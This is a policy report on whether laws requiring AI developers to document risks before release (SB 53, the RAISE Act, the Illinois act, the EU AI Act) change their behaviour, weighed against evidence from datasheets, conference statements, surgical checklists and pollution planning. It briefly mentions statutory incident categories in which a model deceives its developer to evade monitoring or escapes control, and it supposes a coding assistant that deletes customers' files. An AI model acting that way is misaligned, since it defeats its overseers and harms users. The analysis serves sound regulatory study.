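# Does Mandatory Risk Documentation Before Release Change How AI Developers Behave?

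## What the rules require and what would count as a change

Mandatory risk documentation means that the law requires a company to write down what could go wrong with its product, and how it plans to prevent that, before releasing it. Governments have long required this for chemicals, food safety and large building projects. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois extended the requirement to artificial intelligence. A developer covered by one of these laws must have documents describing the risks, tests and safeguards ready when it releases a model or system. Such documents are generally called pre-deployment documentation.

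Scholars of regulation call the wider approach management-based regulation, in which the state requires a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan but does not require a particular result. Lawmakers tend to choose it when companies know far more about the danger than officials do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law in these terms. The state trusts AI companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies some power to check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandated transparency as the right starting point, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

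Both arguments could hold even if no developer behaved any differently. Singer and colleagues write that California's law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and it could do that even if companies carried on as before. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the duty to document also changes what developers do.

### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a company's statement of how it tests its models for severe dangers and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. California law calls it a frontier AI framework. The company's safety and policy staff usually write it, and it applies to every new model until they revise it. Regulators, employees and outside critics read it mainly to learn what the company has promised.

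A system card describes one model's abilities, the tests run on it and their results, and its safeguards. The teams that tested the model write the card before release, and researchers, journalists and business customers read it at launch. California law calls the required version a transparency report.

An impact assessment examines a particular use of AI, and the organisation using the system often has to write it. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, a public body planning to use certain high-risk systems, or a bank planning to use one to score borrowers, must first describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and who will oversee it. The organisation must then notify a national authority of the result.

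The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to write a technical file covering the system's design, training data, test procedures and results, arrangements for human oversight and known limits. The developer must finish the file before the system goes on sale and keep it current. Few people outside government ever see it, but the developer must hold it for ten years in case an authority demands it.

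Development records underlie all of these documents. They are the dated logs of data, test runs, decisions and approvals that engineers produce as they work. Records are audit-ready when an outsider could use them to check a claim in one of the more polished documents. Test logs are valuable as evidence in large part because nobody writes them to impress a reader.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should ask who a disclosure is for and which decisions it will inform. (The article discusses disclosure recommendations from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.) The same questions apply to the laws, because a document can change conduct only if someone acts differently after writing or reading it.

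### What five sets of rules demand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds 500 million dollars. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must describe. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using models inside the company.

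The statute requires a large developer to describe its approach to each matter, publish the description, and then "implement" and "comply with" it. The statute sets no threshold of its own and prescribes no safeguard, but a developer that breaks a commitment in its description violates the statute. The developer can change the commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

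The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet this requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

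Two definitions narrow the scope. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This excludes a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that harms its users one at a time. "Deploy" means making a model available to third parties, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any risk assessment for internal use, by default every three months.

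An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed the assessments of internal use from public view, exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The duty to keep records is also limited. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but the documentation clause does not require developers to keep the test logs behind the summaries.

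The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the Californian clauses nearly word for word. It raises the penalty for repeat violations and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is formally a release gate, meaning that a product cannot lawfully launch until a document exists or someone has accepted it, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, with no analysis of risk. The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), notes that the department can require additional information, so the requirement could become more demanding.

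New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement at first, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois adopted an audit requirement in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the law, describes material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to keep the full audit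 report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and prohibits it from making the auditor's pay depend on the findings.

One of the EU's two separate regimes, the AI Act's high-risk rules, covers systems for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI inside products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices. Developers must run a risk management process, complete the technical file and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most stand-alone uses, developers do this check themselves. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need a notified body, an outside certifier that a government has authorised. These duties were to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August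 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, come under other articles of the Act, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, write a safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. They send both to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, whereas California requires developers to publish theirs. Signing is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must still comply with the articles. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those articles by demanding documents, evaluating models itself,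 imposing fines, and requiring developers to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Rules | What must exist before release | Who must approve it | Maximum penalty | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public framework (large developers); transparency report, at the latest on deployment | Nobody | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement (large developers) | Nobody | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
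| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York; the yearly audit is not tied to a release | Nobody | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management process, technical file, conformity assessment | Usually the developer itself; an outside certifier for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
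| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, a framework and a model report to the AI Office | Nobody | None under the code; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Only the high-risk rules require an outsider to review a finished document before launch, and only for some systems. Other laws tie documents to a launch differently. New York City bars employers from using certain hiring software without a recent bias audit, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

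The fines also differ in size. A company with 10 billion dollars in annual revenue can be fined at most 0.01 per cent of that revenue for a first violation in any of the three states, and up to 3 per cent in the EU. Fines for multiple violations can add up, but at the American rates, avoiding them would rarely justify delaying a valuable product on financial grounds alone. If the state laws do change conduct, much of the change is probably due to something other than the size of the fines.

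### A ladder of change

"Compliance" can mean anything from uploading a PDF to cancelling a release. We can separate this range into five steps, each harder to reach and to observe than the one before.

1. The document exists. The developer has published or filed what the law demands, on time and with every required heading.
2. The document is accurate. The tests took place as described, and the safeguards work as described.
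3. The developer adds tests. It examines its model for a danger that it would otherwise have left unexamined, or examines it more thoroughly.
4. A safeguard or a launch date changes. Someone acts on the analysis by adding a filter, restricting access or holding the model back.
5. Harm falls. Fewer people suffer injury or loss than would have done without the requirement.

Anyone can check online that a document exists, but judging its accuracy requires access to development records or to the staff who did the work. Counting published documents cannot detect what sociologists call decoupling, in which the procedures an organisation displays differ from the work it does. Comparing successive system cards may reveal an added test, though the company may have run that test for years and only now begun to report it. Companies decide on changes to safeguards and launch dates in meetings that outsiders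 rarely hear about.

The steps do not always come in order. A company may postpone a launch by a week because the paperwork is late, without making anyone safer. A new test may take staff away from a better one that no law requires. Evidence that a company has taken a lower step is therefore weak evidence that it has taken a higher one.

The laws differ in how much they require beyond documentation. SB 53 requires the document and bans materially false or misleading statements to keep it accurate. It covers tests and safeguards only by requiring a company to comply with its own framework, so the duty extends only to what the company chose to commit to. The EU's high-risk rules also set substantive requirements for data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and they require the developer to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. These requirements make a change in conduct more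 likely, but they will also make the change harder to attribute to the documents, because they take effect on the same day as the documentation duties.

A fall in harm from catastrophic risks may be impossible to observe for a long time. Suppose incidents large enough to meet SB 53's definition would occur on average once in 20 years without a law and once in 40 years with one, independently and at a steady rate. The chance of seeing none in five years is e^(−5/20), about 78 per cent, without the law, and e^(−5/40), about 88 per cent, with it. Five years without an incident would therefore be only weak evidence that the law had halved the risk rather than had no effect.

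Smaller incidents provide only slightly more to count. California's emergency office must publish annual anonymised totals of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Most categories of incident in these laws require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. There are no earlier totals for comparison, because each law introduced the reporting duty along with its other requirements. A rise in the totals could reflect either greater danger or more candid reporting.

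### What developers would have done anyway

A law changed a developer's behaviour if the developer acted differently from how it would have acted without the law. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, the counterfactual, so in most fields they estimate it from firms the law did not cover or from the trend before the law took effect. Both methods are difficult to apply to frontier AI.

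The trend is a problem because the leading companies started early. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, that September, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. California's lawmakers acknowledged in their findings, in the text that AGORA reproduces, that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, and the findings in the New York State Senate's text repeat the point. The lawmakers objected that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. It would therefore be a mistake to credit SB 53 with all the frameworks that exist in 2026.

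A comparison group is also hard to find. Few companies train models at this scale, and Latham & Watkins expects nearly every developer covered by the California or New York law to be covered by the Illinois law too. Companies publish their frameworks online, where people in Texas can read them as easily as people in California, so comparing states reveals very little. Too few companies fall just above or just below the $500 million threshold for a comparison of the two groups to mean much.

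Developers knew the laws were coming and may have adjusted before the start date, so a before-and-after comparison could understate the effect. They also faced other pressures at the same time. The EU's code has many of the same requirements as SB 53. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary commitment with the White House, which Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) centres on independent audits and internal controls. If one of those companies hires an auditor in 2027, a year before Illinois requires it, the Illinois law, the White House commitment, customers or insurers might have influenced the decision.

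The laws could still have an effect by keeping companies from abandoning what they already do voluntarily. Voluntary frameworks cost money and embarrass the company when the results are bad, so a company under commercial pressure might let them lapse if nothing stopped it. If a law prevented this, practice would stay the same and the law would appear to have had no effect. The companies most likely to change their practices are those that published little beforehand, so an average over the industry leaders could miss the main change.

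Some kinds of evidence partly avoid this difficulty. A document's content is more informative than its existence. If no developer disclosed a particular assessment before the law required it and all of them did afterwards, the law is the most likely cause. Dated internal records can show whether staff ran a test because a lawyer pointed to a statutory clause. Staggered start dates also help a little, and the Illinois audit should be easier to study than the frameworks because neither California nor New York requires one. Older industries are easier still to study because they have thousands of firms, rules that began in different years in different places, and accidents common enough to count. Their products and regulators differ from those of AI, so they are most useful for showing whether a particular way of changing behavior through documentation can work at all.

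The main routes are these:

- Writing out the possible harms may lead the authors to notice some that they had missed.
- A plan may give people tasks and deadlines that they then keep to.
- A product may have to wait until its document exists or an authority has accepted it.
- Publication may expose a weak practice to customers, journalists, investors and rival companies.
- A written promise may become enforceable, so that breaking it brings a penalty or a lawsuit.
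- Staff may do the work properly because an inspector could ask to see it.
- An independent auditor may compare the document with the records and report the gaps.

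## Whether writing the analysis makes developers notice harms

Advocates of documentation have argued for years that people who write about a system's harms will notice more of them and fix them. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed that creators of machine learning datasets answer a standard list of questions about where the data came from, whom it describes and how people should use it. They hoped the datasheets would reduce unwanted bias in AI systems and help other people choose suitable data.

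Suppose a company is building software that ranks job applicants, and the law requires an analysis of its risks. For the analysis to make the software safer, the team has to be asked about risks while it can still change the design. Someone has to spend substantial time on the analysis and know enough to suspect that the software marks down applicants with career breaks. They have to write this down clearly enough for a colleague to test it. Then someone who controls the budget or the launch date has to act on it.

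Any of these steps can fail. If the form arrives a week before launch, the team will have chosen its training data months earlier. A busy engineer may copy the answers from the last product. The analysis may say only that the system "could be biased", without identifying a specific problem to fix. A manager who reads a precise warning may decide that the launch matters more. Most of the studies below measure whether people noticed or recorded a problem, and only a few examine what they did next.

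### Reading a datasheet and writing one

Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) came closest to a controlled test, in an experiment also published as a 2021 paper. Boyd gave 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning the same assignment, in which a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. They received 171 photographs to consider as training data, and Boyd had deliberately included far too many men and light-skinned people. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants, picked at random. Everyone talked aloud while working for about 25 minutes, then answered interview questions that moved gradually towards ethics.

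Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. Advocates hoped for a difference in this direction, but the groups were tiny. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 22 per cent of the time if datasheets made no difference. The datasheet also pointed readers to some of the problems. Boyd had written in it that the photographs came from a website with mostly male, white users, and that the people pictured had not necessarily consented.

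The interviews may matter more than the comparison. All 12 participants without a datasheet had named at least one problem by the end, but five did so only when Boyd asked outright about ethical or legal issues, even though they already knew enough to name one. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so bias in policing was probably on many people's minds. Asking directly seems to help a lot, and a law that requires someone to ask could help for that reason alone. Boyd suspected that the effect would fade with routine, because people who see the same question on every form may start answering "no" out of habit.

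Participants who noticed a problem did not reliably plan to fix it. Several worried about privacy and consent, but only two considered acting on those concerns. Four suggested replacing the dataset altogether, and all four had the datasheet, which is perhaps the study's most encouraging detail. But this was an exercise, and no participant had a manager waiting for the product. One participant said of real workplaces, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

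A larger difficulty in applying the result to the new laws is that Boyd's participants read a datasheet somebody else had written, while the laws require developers to do the writing. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to write answers to the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Some of the questions were about consent, demographic groups and how much the people who collected the data earned.

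The participants thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and helping new colleagues. They did not connect its questions with harms that a system built on the data might cause. They focused on whether the company had approved a dataset for use and thought much less about whether anyone should use it. When they did not know an answer, they typically did not ask anyone else.

Heger and colleagues warn against judging datasheets by this result, because they gave participants the whole questionnaire in a Word document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each question. Still, the contrast with Boyd's readers is plausible, since newcomers have to work out what is odd about a dataset, while the person who made it already sees its oddities as normal. If so, documentation may prompt reflection mostly in its readers, and a file that nobody reads would lose most of that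 benefit.

Designers of documentation tools have rarely checked whether using them makes developers notice harms. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on documenting datasets and found that the original proposals for tools meant to encourage reflection offered no evidence that the tools increased it. Other researchers later evaluated a few of the more popular ones. For 30 of the 51 tools in the review, the designers did not mention involving users or other stakeholders.

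### What researchers wrote when a conference required it

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. Researchers across the field therefore had to write about harms at the same time.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10 per cent of papers had what was in effect an opt-out, such as "not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. Even among theory papers, three quarters of authors wrote something. At the other extreme, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had more than 4,300 words on misuse, fairness, energy use and other concerns, and the team included people whose main job was to analyse them.

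Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and just under half spent less than one. Some who supported the requirement said that thinking the question through was the most valuable part, but many others regarded it as a burden.

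Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, at 30 per cent, and authors usually presented it as a technical advantage. About 24 per cent of the statements discussed bias, 19 per cent privacy, 10 per cent the environment and 6 per cent jobs. Some authors wrote only about benefits, and a few stated flatly that their work could harm nobody.

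The statements that did name a harm varied greatly in usefulness. One team observed that genetic risk scores are more accurate for people of European ancestry, and so could widen gaps in health. Readers could test for this problem and try to correct it. Another team, working on reinforcement learning, ended by saying that any such method might have military uses, including theirs. That is true, but it is hard to see how anyone could act on it.

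The requirement got people to write statements, and it may have introduced some of them to the question of harms. It came too late to do much to change the research, because authors wrote the statement after finishing the work. The organisers had also told them that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process in many ways rewarded minimal effort.

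NeurIPS did have a separate ethics review. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethics experts to examine, and the call for papers warned that a submission might be rejected on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that this warning was hard to reconcile with the promise about the statements and could cause confusion about how much a statement counted towards acceptance.

The following year the organisers dropped the separate statement and put a question about negative impacts into a checklist. By 2024, authors had to say whether they discussed both positive and negative impacts, as shown by the questions reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). Under the current instructions, which appear in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), the organisers reject any paper without the checklist before review, but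 authors may answer "No" to a question if they justify it in a sentence or two.

*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answered "No" on broader impacts, explaining that it briefly mentioned a benefit and did not address any negative effects. The answer is honest, and possibly harmless for a statistics paper, but it completes the item without any thought about harm. This example shows that the form allows such answers, but one paper can't show how common they are.

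### Why the same conference had more success with code

NeurIPS has also used paperwork to change how often researchers release their code, which is much easier to observe than whether they notice harms. In 2019 it introduced a checklist on reproducibility (whether others could repeat a paper's results) and a policy of expecting authors to release code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019.

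Releasing code is an action, so the rise in code sharing is better evidence of changed conduct than a paragraph about ethics. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the checklist, because the code policy began at the same time and sharing was already becoming normal. At ICML, a similar conference held earlier in 2019, about two thirds of accepted papers had code.

The two requirements also differed in ways that probably matter. An author asked to "provide the code" knows exactly what to do, a reviewer can check by opening a link, and sharing code tends to help the author's reputation. When asked to "discuss negative impacts", an author has to decide what counts, can't easily tell when the answer is good enough, and may make the paper look worse by answering well. Most of what the AI laws require is closer to discussing impacts, though a requirement to run a named test and publish the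 score would be closer to providing code.

### What developers put in model cards

A model card is a short document, published with an AI model, that describes the model's intended uses, performance and limits. Model cards predate system cards and are usually shorter. Most are voluntary, so they show what developers choose to write when a template prompts them to consider harms.

Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared ten published cards with the topics that AI ethics guidelines recommend. Five were cards that earlier researchers had praised, and five were for models then popular on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation data, the process or the results. Six included some assessment of the risks of using the model. None explained how the developers protected the privacy of people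 in the data or guarded the model against outside attack.

Ten cards is a small sample, but larger surveys have similar results. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of completion rates on Hugging Face in which developers tended to fill in training details and neglect environmental impact and evaluation. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a similar pattern for datasets on the site. Popular datasets usually have documentation and most others do not, and the documentation that exists has the least detail in its social and ethical fields.

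A developer may leave a field in a model card empty because they never considered the harm, because they considered it and found nothing, or because they found something and preferred not to publish it. Readers can't tell which from the published card, so model cards are much better evidence about disclosure than about whether developers noticed harms.

Bogucka and colleagues also ran one of the larger recent experiments on impact assessments. They gave 235 people, including AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public, either a full assessment report on a proposed AI system or a short card covering its risks and benefits. Participants then wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This matters for the last step of the argument, since an executive who can't follow a risk analysis is unlikely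 to act on it. The experiment doesn't show whether people learn anything from preparing an assessment. Testing that would require randomly assigning AI teams to write an assessment or not, then comparing what they built.

### When a panel reads the analysis and holds the money

Stanford University tried a stronger requirement in its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying for grants from a large AI institute at the university had to describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how they would design the research to reduce those risks. At least two academics from different fields read each statement. The institute did not release the money until the review was complete, but it kept the final decision on funding.

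Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues designed and ran the scheme, and *ESR* (2021), their paper, describes its first year. The scheme covered 41 proposals that year, six large and 35 small. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a further response, and eventually supported every proposal.

The team then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their research. Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a smaller effect. Four could point to a concrete change, including one whose team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six thought the review would shape later decisions, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the project had already collected.

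Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They had no measure of what the researchers would have done without the review. The survey got no response from a third of the projects, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. Researchers may also tend to praise a process that their funding depends on. Still, four concrete changes among 16 people is more evidence than any of the other AI studies here provides.

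The most useful result separates the writing from the review. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the applicants had not written about. Applicants most often mentioned unrepresentative data. Panellists most often added harms to particular groups, such as a tool that poorer people would find hard to use. These applicants had a prompt, an early deadline and money at stake, and in most cases an outsider could still name something they had left out. (Some of the additions may have been minor, and academics reading a proposal usually find something to say.)

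Early statements were also weak because applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by requiring teams to describe what they would do about each risk, a requirement that is harder to satisfy with reassurance.

Expecting a reader also seems to have changed how people wrote. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Developers who publish a risk summary under California's SB 53 might feel similar pressure from journalists and rival laboratories. But they can publish the summary on the day of release, when the design is finished, and nobody has to accept it first. The state laws require developers to write about risks for an audience, but unlike Stanford's scheme, they do not require an informed outsider to reply while the team can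 still change course.

### Surgical checklists: volunteers and a province-wide policy

Surgical research has examined the final step on the ladder, a fall in harm. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item list in eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. They confirmed, for example, that they had the right patient and had given antibiotics on time.

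The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Staff also completed all of six basic safety steps for more patients, with the share rising from 34 to 57 per cent.

Health authorities around the world adopted the idea, and in 2010 Ontario's government began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but deaths within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that chance could explain,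 and complications barely changed.

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out anything like a halving of deaths. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so a modest benefit remains possible. Several things could explain why the two studies' results differ, and they have different lessons for AI.

One explanation is that staff in Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without having the discussion it was meant to prompt. The eight original hospitals had agreed to take part, and had local leaders, training and researchers collecting data. A hospital that has to report a compliance figure can reach 100 per cent by having a nurse fill in the form while everyone else carries on working. On this account, the checklist works when staff discuss it, but a mandate produces completed forms without the discussion.

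Another possible explanation is that the original study overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals were far more like those four than the poorer ones, and may already have been doing most of what was on the checklist. Three months may also have been too short for teams to learn to use the checklist well.

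Neither study can show which explanation matters most, because the hospitals differed in wealth, support and starting point as well as in whether they volunteered. Together, the studies suggest that success among willing, well-supported adopters is a poor guide to what a general requirement will achieve, though the Ontario results don't prove that mandates fail. The same caution applies to good results from AI companies that wrote safety frameworks before any law required them.

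Surgery is also a favourable setting for this kind of requirement. The checklist takes a few minutes and lists specific actions, and the people hearing the answers can stop the operation immediately. An AI risk analysis can take weeks and asks open-ended questions, and the person who could delay the launch may see only a summary. If a province-wide checklist policy had no detectable effect on deaths in surgery, regulators should not expect much from a required AI document unless it also changes who reads the analysis and when they read it.

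## Whether a required risk plan changes how a firm operates

The steps on a surgical checklist suit almost any operating theatre, but factories, meat plants and chemical works differ too much for one list to fit them all. American regulators have therefore required many of them to analyse their own hazards and write their own plans. A plan can do more than an analysis because it gives people tasks to complete.

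### Why a regulator would ask for a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when it makes sense to require firms to do their own planning. A government can instead tell firms which equipment or methods to use, which works when firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. It can also set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let each firm decide how to meet it, but this requires measuring the result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for required planning is strongest when firms vary or change quickly and results are hard to measure, because both alternatives then work badly and firms know their own operations best.

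American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Rules issued in 1996 require each meat or poultry plant to write a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. The plant lists the hazards at every stage, picks the points where it can control them, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Staff then monitor those limits, keep records, and correct the process when a reading is out of range. The government doesn't have to approve the plan beforehand, but inspectors can review it along with the records.

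Frontier AI meets several of these conditions. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, their methods change from one model to the next, and nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The largest developers can also afford the staff to write a serious plan.

Other conditions hold less well for AI developers. A meat plant's managers know that heat kills salmonella, and they can check the temperature with a thermometer. An AI developer may know more than the government and still not know everything its model can do, or whether a safeguard will stop a determined user. Requiring a plan can't draw out that knowledge if nobody has it.

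The regulator also needs to tell a good plan from a bad one. A 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, the auditor for the US Congress, found that the meat inspectors stationed in every plant typically lacked the expertise to evaluate HACCP plans (cited in Coglianese and Lazer). An AI regulator would need people who can judge tests of an AI model's dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

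### When a firm will carry out its own plan

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm as first deciding whether to plan and then, once it has seen what the plan involves, deciding whether to carry it out. Let M be the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and let P₂ be its expected penalty for planning but not acting (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it). A firm that cares only about money carries out the plan when M > −P₂, meaning that it expects to be better off acting than risking the penalty.

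Sometimes M is positive but the firm doesn't know it because it has never looked. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so a firm won't voluntarily spend $150,000 on the planning. If the law makes it plan anyway and it finds the saving, it will act on it without further pressure.

Massachusetts relied on this logic in its Toxics Use Reduction Act. Large users of toxic chemicals had to study their use and write a plan to reduce it, which a state-authorised planner then certified. They did not have to carry out the plan or show it to the public. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, although a facility could count towards the 80 per cent with one small project it would have done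 anyway.

Coglianese and Lazer suspect that, more often, planning costs more than the firm expects to gain and M is also negative. The law then has to compel both planning and follow-through. Enforcing only follow-through can discourage planning. In the example above, suppose planning also had a 10 per cent chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million fixing. The expected gain of $100,000 would become an expected loss of $100,000, and the firm would be better off not planning.

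AI developers will face both situations. While planning, a developer might find that its coding assistant sometimes deletes customers' files. It would want to fix that anyway, because customers would otherwise leave. It might instead find that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and that the only reliable remedy is to delay the launch by three months. Most of the benefit of the delay would go to people who aren't its customers. If the delay would cost $50 million, launching on time would be cheaper even if the developer were certain to be fined $1 million, California's maximum for one violation.

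Managers care about more than fines, including their reputations and sometimes the danger itself. Still, if the model is right, firms required to plan will make cheap fixes, and fixes that also improve the product, well before they delay launches.

### Pollution plans in 14 states

During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal register covering every state, so publicity from the register is unlikely to explain a gap between the two groups.

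Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the planning laws cut their total releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar plants elsewhere, presumably as an average per plant. These plants were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means creating less toxic waste rather than treating it afterwards. On the ladder of change set out earlier, this is a change in what firms do, and it is some of the best evidence that a planning requirement can cause one.

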